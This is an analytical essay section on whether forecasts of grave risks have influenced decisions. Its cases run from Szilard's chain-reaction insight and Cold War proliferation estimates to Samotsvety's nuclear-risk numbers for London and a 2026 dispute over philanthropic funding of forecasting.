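Forecasts can also do harm by making people too confident. Suppose that in a quarter of cases, a forecaster tells the government choosing between A and B that there is a 70% chance of early arrival. If early arrival follows in 70% of those cases, the forecasts prevent an extra 0.1 units of harm on average. If it follows in only 50%, they prevent no extra harm, because A and B then do equally well. If it follows in 40%, the government prevents 0.05 units less harm on average than it would without the forecasts.

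Officials may also misunderstand a forecast made in good faith. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say they would want a figure about a thousand times lower before calling anyone a techno-optimist. They also worry that published estimates will influence later ones. Participants in a future tournament could start from the XPT's medians and adjust them only slightly, so forecasts would agree more without any new evidence.

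Some forecasters may be tempted to exaggerate, especially if they think officials ignore any risk below 1%. Karger and colleagues advise them to report their honest estimate and explain to officials why a smaller risk to a billion lives matters. If officials discovered that forecasters had inflated one estimate to get their attention, they would have good reason to discount the next, even if it was accurate.

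## What decision-makers did with forecasts

Nuclear weapons are the best-documented historical case for judging whether forecasts have ever changed what people did about a grave risk. One physicist saw how a bomb might work twelve years before anyone built one. Governments have been forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons ever since.

### Szilard's chain reaction

In London in September 1933, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard realized that atomic nuclei might release energy on a huge scale. If a nucleus of some element released two neutrons when struck by one, those two could strike two more nuclei and release four, and so on. After 80 doublings, the reaction would involve about 10²⁴ nuclei, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium. Szilard didn't know which element would do this, or whether any would.

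Leo Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 and tried to keep it secret. The British War Office saw no need for secrecy, but the Admiralty took over the patent in 1936 and kept it unpublished. Then chemists in Berlin discovered that uranium nuclei split, and by March 1939 several teams had shown that the splitting releases extra neutrons. Szilard asked other physicists not to publish such results. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway, and in April two German scientists wrote to their country's War Office about a possible new explosive.

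Secrecy worked better from 1940, when American scientists agreed to hold back their papers. One result they withheld was Enrico Fermi's finding that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists tested less pure graphite, judged it unsuitable and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this delayed them. Germany never committed the money and labor a bomb required, so it would probably have failed to build one even with Fermi's result.

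Szilard also helped write the letter, signed by Albert Einstein in August 1939, that warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Roosevelt set up a committee, but the American program stayed small until British scientists reported in 1941 that a bomb was practical. The United States would probably have built one without the letter, perhaps somewhat later.

Szilard's forecast is impressive because he reasoned from a physical mechanism and had no trend to extend. But we remember him because he was right, and have mostly forgotten physicists whose equally bold ideas came to nothing. It is also doubtful that his foresight reduced existential risk. He wanted to stop Nazi Germany from getting the bomb first, so he helped create the weapons that people now worry about.

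### The Franck Report

In June 1945, Szilard and six other scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory signed a report on what would happen after the war. Their chairman was the physicist James Franck. They warned that a surprise attack on Japan would set off a nuclear arms race and make international control much harder to achieve. They wrote that secrecy would protect the United States for only a few years, and that other countries might need three or four years to overcome its head start. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of many countries.

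The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, just over four years later. American intelligence did worse on the same question. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) describes a 1946 estimate that put the first Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By 1948, analysts considered mid-1953 the most probable date, and they repeated that estimate five days before the Soviet test.

The report had little effect. Franck took it to Washington, but it is unclear whether Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, read it. Arthur Compton, who oversaw the Chicago work, attached a note objecting that the report left out the lives a quick end to the war might save. Days later, a panel of four leading physicists, including Compton and Robert Oppenheimer, advised that they saw no acceptable alternative to military use of the bomb.

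The Franck Report was right about the danger of an arms race, but one would probably have begun even if Stimson had followed its advice to demonstrate the bomb. The Soviet Union already had a bomb program, and its spies were supplying American designs. When the United States proposed international control of nuclear energy in 1946, the Soviet Union rejected the plan.

### Kennedy's warning

On March 21, 1963, a reporter asked President Kennedy whether he still had any hope of a treaty banning nuclear tests. Kennedy replied that he was haunted by the feeling that, "unless we are successful," there might be 10 nuclear powers instead of four by 1970, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing as many as 25 (Kennedy, 1963, *The President's News Conference*).

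Five weeks earlier, Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had told him in a memo that at least eight more countries might acquire nuclear weapons within ten years, and that more might follow as the weapons became cheaper to make. According to Yusuf, McNamara also rated each country's motivation to get the bomb as high for China, moderate to high for Israel, and low or unclear for most of the others. Kennedy left out these ratings, which were the best reason to doubt the alarming number he gave the public.

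By 1975, there were six nuclear powers, or seven counting India, which had tested a device in 1974 but called it peaceful. Four of McNamara's eight countries (China, Israel, India and South Africa) eventually built nuclear explosives, though India and South Africa took more than ten years. Australia, Japan, Sweden and West Germany never did.

Governments had meanwhile done much to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned all but underground nuclear tests in August 1963. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept international inspections. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that only North Korea has withdrawn and that no country has produced nuclear weapons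 while subject to the treaty and its safeguards.

Kennedy's warning can't be given much of the credit for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Ireland had proposed an agreement of this kind in 1958, and the United Nations General Assembly had endorsed the idea in 1961. China's first nuclear test, in 1964, gave governments another strong reason to act.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

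A forecast is self-defeating if people act on it and thereby stop it from coming true. Suppose an adviser warns that a country has a 60% chance of building a bomb within ten years. The government responds by offering an alliance, and the country never builds a bomb. The 60% forecast would get a Brier score of 0.36, worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. But if the adviser had added that an alliance would cut the chance to 10%, that forecast would score 0.01. The 60% would then be the chance without an alliance, which nobody could score because nobody saw what would have happened without one.

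Ordinary scoring therefore penalizes some of the most useful warnings. But forgiving every failed warning for this reason would be a mistake, because alarmists can always say that people listened to them. An adviser can guard against this by writing down in advance both probabilities and exactly what would count as acting on the warning. Kennedy made his forecast conditional with the words "unless we are successful", but he gave no probabilities, and the success he meant was a test ban, which governments achieved only in part.

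Pelopidas (2011) argues in *The Oracles of Proliferation* that most countries may never have wanted nuclear weapons, and that American experts wrongly assumed any country able to build them would do so. By the most pessimistic count, only 39 states had ever engaged in nuclear activities that might lead to a weapon. Of the states that had wanted one, 28 gave up and 10 succeeded. Egypt abandoned its program around 1970, even though it had lost a war to Israel in 1967 and knew more about Israel's nuclear program than when it began its own.

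These numbers count against the idea that the bomb spreads automatically, but they don't show that Kennedy's figure was absurd. He was worried about 15 to 25 nuclear powers, which is well below 39. The treaty may be one reason some of the 28 gave up. Alliances are another, because countries under American protection had less need for a bomb of their own.

Researchers have tried to separate these explanations statistically. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reviews 13 studies. Six found less proliferation among treaty members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The most careful study, by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, compared members with similar non-members. It estimated that a country had a 6.65% chance per year of pursuing nuclear weapons if it was not a treaty member and a 1.14% chance if it was. If those rates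 stayed constant, about 50% of non-members and 11% of members would pursue a weapon within ten years.

Some of that difference arises because countries with no interest in the bomb readily joined. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined and all built nuclear weapons, but they may have stayed out to keep that option. Fuhrmann and Lupu adjusted for each country's likelihood of joining, but governments hide their nuclear ambitions, so no adjustment can be complete. According to CSIS, the hidden factors would have to be quite large to reverse the finding.

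Even if the treaty caused the whole difference, it might not explain why Kennedy's figure was so far off. Among 20 capable countries, the treaty would prevent about eight from pursuing a weapon over ten years. By Pelopidas's count, only about a quarter of the states that wanted a bomb got one, so those eight attempts might have produced two more nuclear powers. This estimate is crude, since more attempts might have succeeded without inspections, but two is well short of the gap between seven and 15 or 20.

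Some forecasters at the time did better by asking what each country wanted. In 1962, Leonard Beaton and John Maddox listed ten countries that could build a bomb within about a decade. Their table, which Yusuf reproduces, described China as intent on nuclear weapons and India and Israel as keeping the option open. Of the ten, only those three built nuclear weapons. But after China's test, Beaton changed his mind and warned that there could be 32 nuclear states by 1995. Decades later, Tetlock's proliferation specialists seem to have reasoned much as Beaton and Maddox had in 1962.

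Kennedy's figure was probably too high even for a world without the treaty, though the treaty and American alliances probably kept some countries from building the bomb.

### The missiles that did not exist

Cold War officials acted on some forecasts that were badly wrong. In 1957, American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would have up to 500 intercontinental missiles in place by mid-1961, but it had four. Yusuf finds that such overestimates continued for decades and gave the American security establishment a rationale for building a much larger arsenal than deterrence required. They also encouraged arms control, so their overall effect on the risk of war is hard to judge.

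Yusuf found no sign that analysts had adjusted their estimates to please the government. Both the analysts and the people who planned the arsenal seem to have believed the numbers. Accuracy did not determine whether officials listened in either case, since they ignored the Franck committee's good forecast and used the missile analysts' terrible one.

### Governments after the forecasting tournaments

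US intelligence agencies paid for the tournament that showed how to improve short-range forecasts, but there is little public evidence that it changed how they write their own. Under standards they issued in 2015, analysts choose from seven phrases, such as "likely", which covers anything from 55% to 80%, even though rounding to such categories makes the best forecasters less accurate. In 2020, British intelligence officials launched Cosmic Bazaar, an internal forecasting platform for civil servants.

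Britain and US intelligence have both closed their internal forecasting markets, according to a former British Treasury policy adviser who now runs forecasting workshops for officials.

The adviser's explanation is that forecasters answer questions officials haven't asked. Forecasters may spend weeks on the exact wording of a question, while senior officials often don't know which risks they should be looking at. Numerical forecasts also don't always reach ministers, because a minister's private office may send back a memo containing a raw percentage as too technical. The adviser also recalls ministers who couldn't read a graph properly.

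The adviser thinks probabilities are useful mainly because they expose disagreement. Two officials can both say that a plan will "probably" work and not notice that one means 55% and the other 95%. Once they see the difference, they can find out what one knows that the other doesn't. If this is right, a ministry could gain a lot from forecasting without becoming more accurate, and much of the research on improving Brier scores would be irrelevant.

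This is one person's experience, and the adviser runs workshops, so has a stake in claiming that governments need training more than research. The complaint about funding is specific, though. The adviser says the Bank of England and the team that trains some 50,000 British policy officials were interested in workshops, but no funder would cover the six months needed to get through government procurement.

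### Whether to leave London

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, some people in London wondered whether they should leave in case of nuclear war. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record in earlier contests, tried to answer that question for the month ahead (Samotsvety, 2022). Five of its members and three other forecasters broke the risk into steps and combined their estimates.

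| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| NATO and Russia fight with nuclear weapons within a month | 0.067% |
| London is hit, if they do | 18% |
| A well-informed person fails to leave in time | 25% |
| That person dies | 78% |
| All four | About 24 in a million |

Someone with 50 years left would lose about ten hours of life on average from a 24-in-a-million risk of death. Most people would lose more than that to missed work and inconvenience if they left the city for a month, so the group did not recommend leaving.

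A nuclear expert who reviewed the forecast put the risk about ten times higher, which implied a loss of roughly 100 hours. Someone who expected to lose 50 hours by leaving for a month would stay or go depending on which estimate they believed. The group replied that the expert had underestimated how easily its readers could leave in time and had combined earlier estimates poorly. It calculated that correcting for both would remove most of the gap. Later that month, Peter Scoblic, who studies national security, gave heavily qualified estimates that implied a 3.2% chance of a strike on London within a month, about 270 times the group's figure.

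In October, after Russia's position in the war had worsened, Samotsvety (2022) put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year at 16%. The seven individual forecasts ranged from 0.5% to 42%. The group also advised readers to leave if Russia used a tactical nuclear weapon. By its estimates, such use would raise the chance of a strike on London from about 0.02% to 0.36%. With a rule like this, people know what to watch for and don't have to decide in a panic.

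The October numbers were fragile. The group corrected an error in how it combined the forecasts, and it warned that with so few forecasters, each forecast had a large effect on the total. The forecasters also directly estimated the chance of a strike on London in October at 0.066%, about three times what their step-by-step estimate implied. Russia did not use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine in the following year, but that is only weak evidence that the 16% estimate was too high.

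Samotsvety came closer than most forecasters to linking a probability to a choice, but neither update records anyone who stayed or left because of the forecast. Most Londoners would have stayed anyway, so the advice could only have affected people who were seriously thinking of leaving, or who would have followed the October rule if Russia had used a nuclear weapon.

### Forecasts in grantmaking

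Foundations can act on a forecast more easily than governments because a few people can decide how to spend the money. The clearest public example is Coefficient Giving's call for proposals for better tests of AI. Josh Rosenberg, the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, writes in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* that the XPT partly inspired it. Participants in the tournament had predicted that AI would soon reach top scores on most existing tests, and progress on those tests did little to explain why people disagreed about AI's effects. Coefficient Giving staff told the institute that these findings had played a role, and the public announcement cites the tournament.

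The XPT's forecasts of AI progress were too low, but this didn't undermine Coefficient Giving's decision. If the old tests were going to become too easy for AI even sooner than participants expected, the case for new ones was stronger. The tournament's effect on the decision is less certain. Many researchers had already noticed that AI was becoming too capable for existing tests, so Coefficient Giving might have made the same decision a little later without the tournament.

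Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive have probably influenced more people. Rosenberg notes that 80,000 Hours uses them in its career advice. Someone who changes careers because they expect AGI by 2030 has acted on a forecast, but whether the change reduces risk depends on what they do in the new job and whether the forecast was right.

### The 2026 dispute over funding

In 2026, *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* argued that philanthropists have little to show for their spending on forecasting. It estimated that donors associated with effective altruism had spent close to $100 million on it, much of it on platforms, tools and tournaments. Its author had ranked first for about a year on Manifold, a forecasting site that uses play money, and had made five figures on real-money markets.

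The essay compares forecasting to cryptocurrency, as a tool whose fans look for problems to solve with it. Other causes that the same donors support have freed hens from cages or prevented deaths from malaria, while forecasting has no similar list of better decisions. The essay accepts that a risky grant can be worth making if the possible benefit is large enough, but says donors should stop when the benefit doesn't come. It suggests they have continued because forecasting is fun and has become part of their community's culture.

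Rosenberg partly agrees, replying that forecasting has fallen far short of its promise and admitting to being underwhelmed by how experts and superforecasters have done on AI progress. But Rosenberg says the institute has informed AI companies' policies on when to add safeguards as their models become more capable, advised senior US national security officials and contributed to research at British and American agencies. Most of the details are confidential.

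Nobody outside can check those claims, and Rosenberg's job depends on people believing them. The institute says it shares the details with its funders, who can judge for themselves. One of them, Coefficient Giving, closed its Forecasting Fund in March. This is only weak evidence that the confidential results were disappointing, because a funder can close a program for many reasons.

Forecasts can also influence decisions for the worse. A reader of Rosenberg's reply argued that AI companies' safety policies are poor, and that superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk may have made them worse. Rosenberg answered that the institute's work with companies has mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and experts largely agree. That agreement makes it less important which group the companies listened to, but both groups could be wrong.

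Rosenberg also objected to the comparison with malaria nets, arguing that think tanks and organizations that publish data have diffuse effects too, and that few of them can prove they changed a decision. This is reasonable, but the case for forecasting then depends on whether it is better than other research that is equally hard to evaluate. Another reader pointed out that almost all of Rosenberg's examples involve AI, so forecasting should be compared with other ways of making AI safer. Rosenberg broadly accepted this.

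Others in the debate thought forecasting hadn't had long enough to prove itself. One of them, a grant adviser who is also a superforecaster, argued that more research on precision is probably not worthwhile, because no important institution would respond differently to a 63% forecast and a 65% one. While investigating a grant to start a forecasting program at a security think tank, the grant adviser found that almost everyone interviewed valued the work that goes into forecasts, such as choosing useful questions and bringing disagreements into the open, and saw accuracy as a side effect. This fits the former Treasury adviser's account, but people's impressions of a method are weak evidence that it improves their decisions.

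The "too early" defense is weaker for Tetlock's methods than for cheap AI forecasts or forecasts of what a policy would do, which are much newer. Tetlock's tournament ended more than ten years ago, long enough for governments to have adopted its methods if they found them useful. Rosenberg expects AI to let officials include confidential documents and ask exactly the question they care about. That could fix the problem of irrelevant questions, but only for officials who know what to ask.

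One organizer of AI Digest's yearly forecasting surveys was less sure than either side. The organizer wrote that the surveys are meant to show whether AI is progressing faster than people expected and whose forecasts deserve attention, not to inform important decisions directly. Setting up the 2026 survey took the organizer only 18 hours, but doing it was still a borderline decision.

### The missing experiment

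No published controlled study seems to have tested whether giving officials forecasts changes their choices about grave risks. During the 2026 dispute, a researcher connected with the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of research results, was running a randomized trial of how forecasting affects decisions and knew of no others.

Such a trial would be fairly simple for a foundation that makes hundreds of grants. Staff would first record a provisional decision on each proposal. They would then get half the proposals, chosen at random, back with a forecast of what the grant would achieve, and the rest with only a request to reconsider. The foundation could compare how often staff changed their minds in each group to see whether the forecasts had any influence, and follow up on the grants a few years later to see whether the changes were improvements.

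Comparing only the final approval rates would be much less informative. If forecasts raised the share of approved proposals from 50% to 60%, researchers would need about 385 proposals in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If forecasts led staff to approve some proposals they would otherwise have rejected, and to reject equally many they would otherwise have approved, the approval rate wouldn't change.

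A government makes few decisions about how to prevent a pandemic or regulate AI, and it may take decades to learn whether they were right. Researchers could still ask officials to choose between policies in realistic exercises, with and without forecasts. These exercises would show whether officials understand forecasts and respond to them sensibly, but not whether they would do so when budgets and careers are at stake.
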